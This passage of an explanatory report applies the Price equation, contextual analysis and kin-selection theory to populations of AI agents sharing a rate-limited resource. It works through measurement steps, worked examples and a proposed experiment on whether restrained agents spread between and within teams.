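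Which population did best depended on whether there was room for more than about half the agents. When there was, mixed populations that learned had the fewest overloads, close to zero when capacity exceeded about 60% of the number of agents. When there was less room, the simplest population did best and identical models that learned did worst. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should use different models that learn.

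The advice for scarce resources does not follow from the comparison. Johnson labels the simplest population "identical LLMs", but each of its agents decided independently and at random whether to try for the resource, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and one place, this rule overloads the resource about 26% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed population that learned and formed groups. This shows that well-calibrated randomness works, but to calibrate it, the cars would need to know how many cars there were and how many stations were free.

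Among the populations that learned, mixing models helped when resources were scarce, because identical learners could all act together. By Johnson's measure, the variance in demand can be as high as 49 when seven agents act as one block, but it is at most 19 when they form two opposing groups of three with one agent on its own.

An agent could also score well mainly by holding back. When there was room for only one agent, those that followed their model's forecast in the population with groups won 84% of rounds. Holding back during an overload counted as a win, and overloads occurred in 91.5% of rounds, so most of these wins came from staying away. An operator who copied the top scorers would therefore have copied agents that seldom used the resource. As these agents spread, overloads would become less common and trying to use the resource would win more often. This advantage to the rarer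 behaviour can maintain a mixture.

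## Whether the between-group term shows that groups matter

The between-group term is only a covariance, and it can differ from zero even if every agent would have left just as many copies in any other team. So far, this report has treated the term as selection between teams, as many researchers do. Zandee and his colleagues label the equation's two terms "group selection" and "individual selection" in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*. Twyman and Gardner (2025) define group selection as the part of natural selection that operates between groups in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*.

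In the common pool, an exploitative agent leaves two copies and a restrained agent leaves one, whoever their teammates are. The between-group term is still −0.09 copies per agent, because Team B has more exploitative agents. Abolishing the teams would change nothing, so an operator should not take the negative term as evidence that competition between teams makes restraint less common.

Elliott Sober described the problem in 1984 with an example about height. If taller organisms have more offspring regardless of which group they are in, a group of tall organisms will increase in number faster than a group of short ones. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, discusses a version in which all members of each group are the same height. The Price equation then assigns all the selection to the between-group term, although only individual height affects reproduction. Philosophers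 call such effects *cross-level by-products*.

When all the agents in the simulation by Zandee and his colleagues harvested from a single stock, the group term for restraint was negative in most intervals. That may not mean that groups mattered, since groups with more unrestrained harvesters may have grown only because each of those harvesters took more. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, avoids the issue by using the two-level Price equation without making any claim about causes.

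### Contextual analysis

In 1987 the biologists Heisler and Damuth proposed a way to separate by-products from effects of the group, using a method from the social sciences. *Contextual analysis* treats the average trait of an agent's team as a second trait of the agent, and fits a linear regression of fitness on both:

fitness = constant + β₁ × own trait + β₂ × team's average trait + error

Here β₁ is the difference in fitness between a restrained agent and an exploitative one in equally restrained teams. The *group coefficient*, β₂, is the number of copies an agent gains as its team goes from fully exploitative to fully restrained while its own type stays the same. If β₂ is zero, an agent's team does not help predict its fitness once we know its type.

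β₂ equals the slope of fitness across teams minus the slope within teams. In the common pool, the share of restrained agents is 0.6 higher in Team A than in Team B, and Team A's agents leave 0.6 fewer copies on average, so the slope across teams is −1. Restrained agents leave one fewer copy than their exploitative teammates, so the slope within teams is also −1, and β₂ is zero. When budgets follow results, the slope is 1.7 across teams and −0.3 within them, so β₂ is +2.

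With fixed quotas, the two measures disagree in the opposite way. Both teams leave ten copies, so the between-group term is zero, but β₂ is about +0.18. An exploitative agent leaves 1.10 copies in Team A and 1.04 in Team B, while a restrained agent leaves 0.97 in Team A and 0.82 in Team B. Both types do better in Team A because they compete with fewer exploitative teammates for the ten places.

The change in the restrained share is the sum of an individual part, β₁ times the variance of the trait, and a group part, β₂ times the variance of the team averages. The table compares this split with the Price equation's, in percentage points.

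| Allocation rule | Between-group term | Within-group term | Group part | Individual part | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets follow results | +8.3 | −2.6 | +9.7 | −4.1 | +5.7 |
| Fixed equal quotas | 0 | −2.8 | +1.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 |
| One common pool | −6.0 | −10.7 | 0 | −16.7 | −16.7 |

In all three cases, the group part is closer than the between-group term to the difference the teams made. We can measure that difference by working out what would have happened if half the agents in each team had been restrained. With budgets that follow results, the restrained share would have fallen by 4.1 points instead of rising by 5.7. The difference, 9.7 points before rounding, equals the group part. Under fixed quotas, the share would have fallen by 4.1 points instead of 2.8, so the uneven teams slowed the decline by a little over one point, even though neither team outgrew the other.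 In the common pool, the share would have fallen by 16.7 points whether the teams were even or uneven.

When budgets follow results, the between-group term is too low because it includes what restrained agents give up, and Team A has more of these agents. If each of them gave up 0.5 copies instead of 0.3, the term would fall from 0.153 to 0.135 copies per agent, even though teammates would benefit from restraint as much as before.

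*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* measures selection on male aggression in real populations with contextual analysis instead of the Price equation, because the equation can count a by-product of individual selection as selection on groups.

### Which method measures group selection?

The philosopher Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, prefers the contextual approach. He mainly argues that an individual's trait and its group's average are correlated traits, like accuracy and token use in the language-model market, so selection on one looks like selection on the other unless we control for the first.

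Okasha's hardest case is a population of five groups with different mixes of large and small organisms. Each group has a fixed quota of twenty offspring, but within each group a large organism leaves more than a small one. The share of small organisms falls from 50% to 29%. The Price equation attributes the whole loss of 21 points to selection within groups. Contextual analysis gives a loss of 35 points from individual selection and a gain of 14 from group selection, although no group left more offspring than any other.

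This looks wrong, because biologists usually assume that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level. Okasha replies that "group fitness" has two meanings. It can mean the number of new groups that a group founds, and selection on groups in this sense clearly requires some groups to found more than others. It can also mean the average number of offspring a group's members leave, as in both methods here, and whether selection requires differences in that average is the point in dispute. He admits that no argument can settle the matter, since anyone may stipulate what "group selection" means. In a 2006 book he came to favour the Price equation for fixed quotas, though not in general.

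Gardner objects that contextual analysis does not measure selection of groups. Its regression explains the fitness of individuals, and the group is only part of their surroundings. In the between-group term, the group is the thing selected and has its own trait and fitness. Gardner therefore thinks that only the between-group term captures group selection in the traditional sense.

Gardner makes a good case about what the words mean, but that does not make the −0.09 in the common pool an effect of the teams. The between-group term shows whether restrained teams are outgrowing others, but an operator who wants to know whether agents do better for having restrained teammates needs the group coefficient. Even that does not prove causation, as Okasha warns, since restrained teams might also have better tools.

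Bourrat rejects both methods. He argues that the two levels can be independent only in a weak sense, because a group's fitness consists of its members' fitness. In this weak sense, it should be possible to change the strength of selection on individuals without changing it on groups. He tests this with two groups of two. When he lowers one member's trait but keeps its number of offspring the same, the slope within its group falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the slope between groups rises from 0.5 to 1. Contextual analysis fails a similar test, in which the group coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.85.

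This test may be stricter than an operator needs. In the two-team example, an agent that changed its behaviour would change both its own fitness and its teammates'. If one agent in Team B became restrained and budgets still depended on results, β₁ and β₂ would stay at −0.3 and +2 copies.

Bourrat proposes measuring each individual's trait in isolation and attributing to the group only what changes when the individual is among others. Isolating a cell from an organism is difficult, but an operator can easily run one agent alone and count its calls. If the agent sends ten calls alone and twenty in a team, the extra ten come from its interaction with the team.

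### Are group selection and kin selection the same?

In the kin-selection calculation for the two teams, each restrained agent gained 0.72 copies from its more restrained team and gave up 0.3. Multiplying the gain and the loss by the variance of 0.25 gives +0.18 and −0.075 copies per agent, the group and individual parts of contextual analysis. Both calculations use the same regression, so Okasha counts as group selection what Gardner counts as the benefit of having related partners.

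Gardner and many others conclude that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process. Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, illustrates the claim with a model in which an individual's fitness is

(*x*/*y*)(1 − *y*)

where *x* is its own competitiveness and *y* is its group's average. As with the plants competing for light, competitiveness settles at 1 − *F*. But *F*, the share of variation that lies between groups, is also the correlation between group members. A biologist can therefore explain lower competitiveness by closer relatedness within groups or by greater differences between them, and the number is the same.

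According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept that kin selection and multilevel selection are formally equivalent, but a growing number do not. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, van Veelen (2020), one of the most persistent critics, calls the equivalence claim "not true and not relevant". He argues that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. He also thinks that much of the evidence on whether cultural group selection shaped human behaviour can be assessed without the rule.

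The disagreement depends partly on what *b* stands for in Hamilton's rule. With random teams of four, in the case where mixed teams did best, the restrained share settled at 58%. If we estimate *b* by regression in this case, it is about 3.4 when restrained agents are very rare and about −0.4 when nearly all agents are restrained. Hamilton's rule gives the right direction of change at every step if we estimate *b* again each time. If we keep the first value, the rule wrongly predicts that restraint will take over completely.

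Van Veelen's later paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, deals with this through a series of nested rules. The simplest covers traits that affect only their owner's fitness, and it is enough for the common pool. The classical Hamilton's rule adds a constant effect on others, which fits the case where budgets follow results. The random teams of four need a further term, because the effect of adding a restrained agent depends on how many the team already has.

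Few researchers reject equivalence outright. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of models of group selection and related theories, and found that 68 discussed the question. Of these, three denied equivalence, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 39 made it depend on the model or the case, and 14 accepted the mathematics but held that the theories explain different things. One author classified all the studies, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

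Either calculation gives an operator the right total for a completed step. Martins and Nomura point out that neither shows what caused that total, which depends on how the fitness differences arose. In the common pool, we know that teammates had no effect only because we know the rule for copying.

### Where to draw the lines

The between-group term also depends on which agents we put in the same group. Suppose budgets follow results, two owners each have half the restrained agents and half the exploitative agents from both teams, and the restrained agents run on one base model and the exploitative ones on another. The restrained share rises by 5.7 points however we group the agents, but the split between the within-group and between-group terms changes completely. The last column shows the result if each group had a fixed quota of ten agents instead.

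| Agents grouped by | Between-group term (points) | Within-group term (points) | Change under fixed quotas (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | +8.3 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Owner | 0 | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Base model | +5.7 | 0 | 0 |

A quota for each owner does not hinder the spread of restraint, because Team A's agents can still multiply at the expense of Team B's within each owner's quota. A quota for each base model stops the spread, and a quota for each team makes restraint decline. Before setting a quota, an operator should therefore check how much of the gain in restraint comes from selection between the groups whose sizes the quota would fix.

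Sober and David Sloan Wilson proposed a rule for choosing the groups, which counts individuals as a group only if each one's trait affects the others' fitness. By this rule, the two teams are groups when budgets follow results but not in the common pool, so the misleading −0.09 disappears. The rule does not settle the dispute over fixed quotas, where teammates clearly affect one another's fitness.

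Contextual analysis also requires us to choose the groups. If we group the agents by owner, both groups have the same average, so the regression cannot estimate an effect of that average. Results can also depend on the scale against which researchers compare individuals. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* compares each animal's social behaviour with its own group's in the same year, but compares groups across all 19 years of data.

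### Selection without fixed groups

In *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, Doekes and Hermsen (2024) point out that one can divide any population in "countless arbitrary ways", and that the split means little unless the groups are real clusters of interaction. Instead of choosing a single set of groups, they cover the population with overlapping circles of a given radius. They calculate the average selection within the circles and the covariance between the circles' average traits and average fitness, then repeat this for many radii.

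They applied the method to a simulation of altruism. Individuals live on a plane, move slowly, and compete with others nearby. An altruist reproduces less but helps everyone around it, and competition reaches four times as far as help. Nobody is altruistic at the start. Offspring inherit their parent's level of altruism, with occasional mutations.

The individuals form colonies in a regular pattern. Altruistic colonies become dense, but less altruistic mutants then spread inside each one until it dies out. A neighbouring colony splits in two and fills the gap, and more altruistic colonies are more likely to split. Altruism increased over thousands of generations. When the researchers shuffled the individuals' positions at every step, altruism did not evolve.

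During the first 3,200 generations, selection opposed altruism within circles of up to about four times the range of help. These circles usually contained members of only one colony. Selection favoured altruism within circles large enough to include competing colonies. After altruism stopped increasing, selection within small circles still opposed it, but selection between those circles cancelled the loss.

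The circles also showed that altruists were clustered even within colonies. As a result, selection against altruism was strongest within circles of only half the range of help and weakened as the circles grew. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, an earlier analysis of the same simulation, used whole colonies as groups, so it could not detect this clustering.

A second simulation was closer to the overuse of a pool. Pathogens spread between neighbouring hosts on a grid, and a strain that spread too fast used up the hosts around it. Selection favoured faster transmission at distances below about five grid squares and slower transmission beyond that. The transmission rate eventually levelled off, but in a constantly mixed population it kept rising.

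The covariance between circles can contain by-products, just as the between-group term can, so the shuffling is better evidence that local structure mattered. It changed only who was near whom, not the rules for helping and competing.

### When teams, owners and base models overlap

Agents have no natural position on a plane. If teams belong to departments and departments to companies, an operator can apply the Price equation at each level in turn, much as Doekes and Hermsen do with wider and wider circles. But groups based on team, owner and base model often overlap without nesting. Two agents may share a team but not an owner, and a third may run on the same model in another company, so there is no single order from near to far.

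Each kind of membership can matter for a different reason. Agents that share a rate limit suffer from one another's overuse, whoever owns them. Owners matter because they decide which agents to copy, and the result can depend on which agents they compare. In the game studied by Huynh and colleagues, selection favoured a different language model when players compared payoffs across a larger population instead of at one table. The range of comparison affected who copied whom, whereas a grouping that an analyst chooses afterwards does not.

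Agents that share a base model resemble one another even if they never interact. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, users copied the choice of model along with the instructions, so one base model could replace another throughout the population. If we grouped users by model, this replacement would appear as selection between groups, even if each assistant's success had nothing to do with how many others ran on the same model. But sharing a model can also affect agents' success, as in the Minority Game, where agents on the larger model crowded one another out.

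Overlapping memberships make these effects easier to separate. A single regression can include the average restraint of an agent's team, of its owner's agents and of the agents on its base model. If fitness depends only on the agent and its team, as in the two-team example, the coefficients for owner and base model will be zero. This works only if the three averages vary independently enough. If every team runs on its own base model, for instance, the team and model averages are identical, and the operator would have to run some teams on a mix of models to tell the two effects apart.

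## How to measure the two terms in a real population of agents

To measure both terms, an operator needs to know which agents were running at the start of an interval, each one's group and trait, and which of them each agent running at the end descends from. Descent is the easiest of these to lose track of, because people can paste a prompt without recording where it came from.

To trace descent in the simulation behind *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, Rutger Hermsen gave every individual a unique ID at the start of an interval. Offspring inherited their parent's ID, and at the end Hermsen counted the living individuals with each ID. The method allows generations to overlap, because a survivor keeps its ID and counts as one of its own descendants. Zandee and his colleagues used the same method in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social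 metabolism* and also counted imitators as descendants of the agents they copied. Biologists call a split into two terms based on these counts MLS1, the first of two kinds of multilevel selection.

For AI agents, the steps would be:

1. Decide what counts as the thing copied: a prompt, a whole configuration or a choice of model.
2. Give every running agent an ID, and record its group and its trait value.
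3. Give each new agent the ID of the agent it was copied from. If a running agent takes over another's settings, replace its ID as well, so that every agent at the end has exactly one ancestor.
4. At the end of the interval, count the agents that carry each ID and measure their traits.
5. Divide each count by the average count to get relative fitness.
6. Calculate the covariance of relative fitness and trait over all the starting agents. Then calculate the between-group term, weighting each group by its size at the start. The difference between the two is the within-group term.
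7. For each starting agent that left descendants, take the average trait of its descendants minus its own trait, and multiply by its relative fitness. The sum, divided by the number of starting agents, is the transmission term.
8. Check that the three terms add up to the observed change, then hand out new IDs and repeat.

An agent that someone writes from scratch has no ancestor, so its effect on the average belongs to none of the three terms. The operator should count such agents separately.

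Suppose Team A has four restrained agents and one exploitative agent, and Team B has one restrained agent and four exploitative ones. During one month, the operator shuts down B4 and B5 and replaces them with copies of A1 and A5. B1 keeps running but switches to A2's prompt. Someone then edits the copy of A1, making it exploitative.

| Agent at the start | Trait value | Descendants at the end | Restrained descendants |
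|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 and A4 | 1 | 1 each | 1 each |
| A5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 and B3 | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
| B4 and B5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half the agents are restrained at the start and half at the end. The restrained agents left six of the ten descendants, so selection raised the restrained share by 10 percentage points. Team A's agents left 1.6 descendants each on average, 0.6 above the mean of one, and the team's restrained share was 0.3 above the population's. Team B was below by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.6 × 0.3, or +18 points. The within-group term is the remainder, 10 − 18 = −8 points. The edited prompt accounts for the transmission term of −10 points, which cancels the gain from selection.

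### How long to measure, and for which groups

Team A's extra descendants all work in Team B. The method still counts them as Team A's, because their ancestors were there at the start. This is a problem if the interval is longer than the groups last.

Suppose an operator draws new random teams of four every week from a large population in which budgets follow results, as in the earlier examples. Half the agents are restrained at first, and their share rises by 7.9 percentage points in three weeks. If the operator measures each week and adds up the terms, selection between teams contributes +16.7 points and selection within them −8.9. If the operator measures once over the whole three weeks, using the first week's teams, the figures are +7.0 and +0.9. Selection within teams then seems to favour restraint, although restrained agents did worse than their exploitative teammates every week. This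 happens because the original teams no longer exist after the first week, so most of the later advantage of being restrained is counted in the within-group term.

Long intervals also blur selection and transmission. If an agent's copies come to differ, some may leave more descendants than others, and the method counts this selection as transmission. Very short intervals contain few copies, so chance has a large effect on the measurements. Doekes and Hermsen dealt with this by calculating the terms at every time step of their simulation and adding them up over thousands of generations.

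If an operator duplicates and closes whole teams, it makes sense to count teams as well as agents. Counting teams measures the second kind of multilevel selection, MLS2, in which a group's fitness is the number of groups it leaves and changes inside the group count as transmission. Hermsen calculated selection both ways for the same simulated colonies and used the second to separate colony births from deaths. Altruistic colonies divided more often and died less often, and their lower death rate contributed twice as much to selection as their higher division rate. An operator could use the same calculation to find out whether restraint spreads because restrained teams get duplicated or because exploitative ones get closed.

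Agents that share work only some of the time may have no clear teams. Hermsen had a similar problem with colonies, because a colony about to divide could look like one colony at one moment and two at the next. Hermsen used two thresholds, adding a border only where the population density fell very low and removing it only when the density rose well above that level. An operator who infers teams from shared traffic could use two thresholds in the same way, to avoid recording a new team every time traffic drops for an hour.

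### What to count as fitness and as restraint

Zandee and his colleagues note that researchers define cultural fitness in conflicting ways, and that wealth or mass could replace the number of descendants as its measure. For AI agents, the obvious alternatives are revenue and share of available compute.

Compute share can mislead if the operator weights agents by compute only at the end of the period. Suppose half the agents are restrained and use one unit of compute each, while the other half are exploitative and use two. During the month, nobody copies an agent or shuts one down. If the operator takes the compute each agent used as its fitness, the covariance is −16.7 points, as if exploitation had spread. To avoid this, the operator has to weight agents by compute at the start as well, and use the growth in each agent's compute as its fitness. The covariance is then zero. The operator is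 then also tracking the restrained share of compute, which is a third here, instead of the restrained share of agents.

The two terms add up to the change in the share of restrained agents only if they are calculated from the number of copies made of each agent, not from its revenue. Revenue is a cause of copying, and it may be closely related to the number of copies if the operator always copies the agents that earn most.

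The size of the transmission term depends on how the trait is defined. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, a user could copy another user's model and attitude but not the program that the other user's assistant ran, since users usually cannot see it. If the trait is the attitude, nearly every copy is exact. If the trait is how often the program holds back, the transmission term is larger, because each copy gets a new program that may behave quite differently from the original. Part of this change is probably a return to the average, since some programs did unusually well and their replacements will be more typical.

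Measuring behaviour is better if the question is whether the pool will survive, but an agent's logs also reflect its workload. An agent with a busy month sends more calls and finishes more work, so exploitation would appear to help an agent finish more work even if its settings made no difference. Giving agents a standard test before the interval avoids this problem. Willis and colleagues used such a test and repeated it 30 times because some programs made random choices.

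The choice in the first step of what counts as the thing copied also affects whether a change is counted as selection or transmission. Suppose an operator moves five agents to a cheaper model and keeps their restrained prompt, but the new model follows it badly and overuses the pool. This is a failure of transmission if prompts are the thing copied, but it counts as selection if model choices are, because the cheaper model has gained five descendants.

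### Separating selection from chance and biased copying

In the example with ten agents, Team A left eight of the ten descendants. If every place at the end had gone to an agent picked at random, Team A would have left eight or more about 5% of the time. Under such random copying, the standard deviations of the two terms are

between-group term: √(*FV*/*N*)

within-group term: √((1 − *F*)*V*/*N*)

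where *N* is the number of agents, *F* is assortment and *V* is the variance of the trait. With ten agents, these are 9.5 and 12.6 points, so the measured loss of 8 points within the teams could easily be chance. With a thousand agents they fall to 0.9 and 1.3 points. The between-group term is noisier than this if the operator closes or duplicates whole teams, because teammates then share the same luck.

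If we know the copying rule, we can remove some of the chance by using each agent's expected number of descendants instead of its actual number. Hermsen did this with each individual's probability of reproducing and dying. In the language-model market, we could credit each of the five most profitable agents with a fifth of a copy for every vacancy, whichever one the researchers copied. This does not remove earlier luck, such as an agent ending up in a good team.

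Averaging over many intervals also helps to detect weak selection. Once altruism had stopped increasing in Hermsen's simulation, selection within colonies still lowered it by 0.00038 per interval on average, while selection between colonies raised it by 0.00042. Neither effect would be visible in the average level of altruism, which stayed almost constant. However, consecutive intervals resemble one another, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent measurements. Hermsen therefore averaged the intervals in blocks and made the blocks longer until the estimated error stopped changing. If the operator can run the population several times, comparing the separate runs is a simpler way to estimate the error.

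Copying can be biased even if every error is random. In one version of the simulation, Hermsen set any negative level of altruism to zero, which cut off some downward mutations and so pushed the average up. A similar bias can arise in a population with two types of agent. If 5% of each type's copies switch to the other type, and only 10% of the agents are restrained, the restrained share rises from 10% to 14% without any selection, because there are many more exploitative agents to switch.

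A neutral run, like the one in the market experiment, shows the effect of such bias without selection. Both selection terms should average zero in this run, so it also helps expose mistakes in the records. Each model needs its own neutral run, because the bias may differ between models. Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with the other models they tried. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5.

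### Price equations for firms and for learning algorithms

In *From Firms to Computation*, Michael Harré proposes a multilevel Price equation for organisations that employ both people and AI agents. The trait is *performance*, or how well a person, agent or group does its work, and *fitness* is whether it gains influence. Harré suggests measuring an AI agent's performance by its accuracy and speed, and its fitness by how often the organisation deploys it and how much compute it gets. Separating the two is useful because a team can do excellent work and still have low fitness if the organisation never expands it or copies its methods.

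Harré's equation has a between-group term and two within-group terms, one for people and one for AI agents. It also has two cross terms. One is the covariance of people's fitness with the performance of the AI agents they work with, which is positive if the people who advance fastest tend to have the best AI agents. The other is the covariance of AI agents' fitness with the performance of the people they work with.

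The cross terms don't belong in an equation for the change in average performance, though they may be worth knowing. Suppose two people perform equally well, and each works with one AI agent. One agent has a performance of 1 and the other 0. The person with the better agent gains influence and has a relative fitness of 1.5, while the other person has 0.5. The two agents stay equally influential. Average performance does not change, because influence has only moved between equally good people. But the first cross term is +0.25 and all the others are zero, so Harré's equation gives a rise in average performance. If everyone worked equally with every agent, the cross terms would always be zero.

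Harré also gives every group equal weight, regardless of size, and leaves out transmission. An exact version would treat the people and the AI agents in each group as two subgroups and apply the ordinary split again.

No one has yet tested the equation against data. Harré discusses trading firms, Amazon's automated scheduling of workers, the organisation that manages internet domain names and the lobster fisheries of Maine, but does not calculate a covariance for any of them. Harré lists how to measure the cross terms in a real organisation as an open question.

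Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, applies the Price equation to learning algorithms. The change in an average parameter is

change = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**

For a single trait, **M** is its variance and **f** is the slope of fitness on the trait, so **Mf** is the covariance in the Price equation. The *bias* **b** covers direct changes to the parameter, as the transmission term does, and **ξ** is random noise. Most training algorithms adjust a single set of parameters rather than a population. Frank includes them by replacing the variance and the slope with quantities that the algorithm calculates from how performance changes near the current parameter values.

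Frank also splits **Mf** by group, which lets an operator diagnose a change in either term. The between-group term is the variance between teams times the slope of fitness across them. If it shrinks, the teams may have become more alike, or budgets may no longer depend on results, and these two problems need different remedies.

Frank also distinguishes between inherited and uninherited learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave a well-known example of uninherited learning. In Frank's simplified version, each individual is a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string in about a million succeeds. Each individual tries random changes to its string during its lifetime and leaves more copies if it finds the successful string, but the copies start from its original string. Individuals that start closer to the successful string find it more often, so selection can gradually move the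 population towards it. AI agents' notes on past work can be either kind of learning. If a new agent gets only the original prompt, the notes matter only through their effect on the number of copies. If it also gets the notes, any change they make to its behaviour enters the transmission term.

Some learning algorithms already select groups. *Epigenetic opportunities for evolutionary computation* describes MLSGA, an algorithm that searches for better solutions by dividing candidate solutions into collectives of similar individuals and applying selection to both the individuals and the collectives. Frank's treatment of such methods is purely theoretical.

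### An experiment that would measure both terms

No published study appears to have calculated the between-group and within-group terms for a population of language-model agents. The closest is *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the Price equation to lineages of whole trained models. In an experiment with very small models, it tracks how much selection changed the population's average risk, a measure of expected error, but does not split that change by group. Willis and colleagues had both competing teams and copying but compared only the outcomes. Tonini and Galke had no copying, and Pilgrim and colleagues had no teams.

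An experiment to fill this gap could use 240 agents on a rate-limited service, half of them restrained, in sixty teams of four or twelve teams of twenty. Under three alternative allocation rules, teams would contribute copies in proportion to their results, in equal numbers, or in proportion to what their agents draw from one common pool. Separately, the researchers would either place 5% of the copies in other teams or reshuffle all of them into new random teams. A team that doubled in size would split in two. These choices give twelve conditions, plus neutral runs.

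If restraint had the same benefits and drawbacks as in the two-team example, the terms in the first period, in percentage points, would be:

| Allocation rule | Between, teams of 4 | Within, teams of 4 | Between, teams of 20 | Within, teams of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets follow results | +5.7 | −3.0 | +1.1 | −3.9 |
| Fixed equal quotas | 0 | −3.1 | 0 | −3.9 |
| One common pool | −4.2 | −12.5 | −0.8 | −15.8 |

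These figures assume that teams are initially formed at random. The benefit and the drawback may differ for real agents, so the researchers should first estimate both in teams with a fixed mix of agents. Under random copying, chance alone would make the two terms vary between runs, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.8 points for teams of four. Averaging ten runs would reduce these to 0.5 and 0.9.

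Copying between teams would matter from the second period on. When budgets follow results, restraint should keep declining in teams of twenty if the operator reshuffles them. If only 5% of copies move, chance makes the teams less alike, and by the earlier formula *F* passes the threshold of 0.15 after three periods. Restraint should therefore fall at first and then begin to recover. This reversal would test the theory better than a difference in the final shares, because few other explanations predict it at that point.

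The researchers should record diversity within and between teams in each period, because a population of mixed teams can have the same share of restrained agents as a population of uniform teams.

Willis and colleagues have already released most of the software needed. Each model writes its strategy as a program in advance, so hundreds of agents can play without a call to the model in every round. The researchers would have to add lasting teams and the allocation rules. Fixed programs cannot be rewritten mid-game when their team is losing, so a smaller version with live agents would be a useful check.

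Experimenters should also repeat the experiment with different starting strategies, because the mix of candidates can affect the result. In the collective-risk game studied by Huynh and colleagues, the model that selection favoured could change when the researchers removed one of the other candidates.
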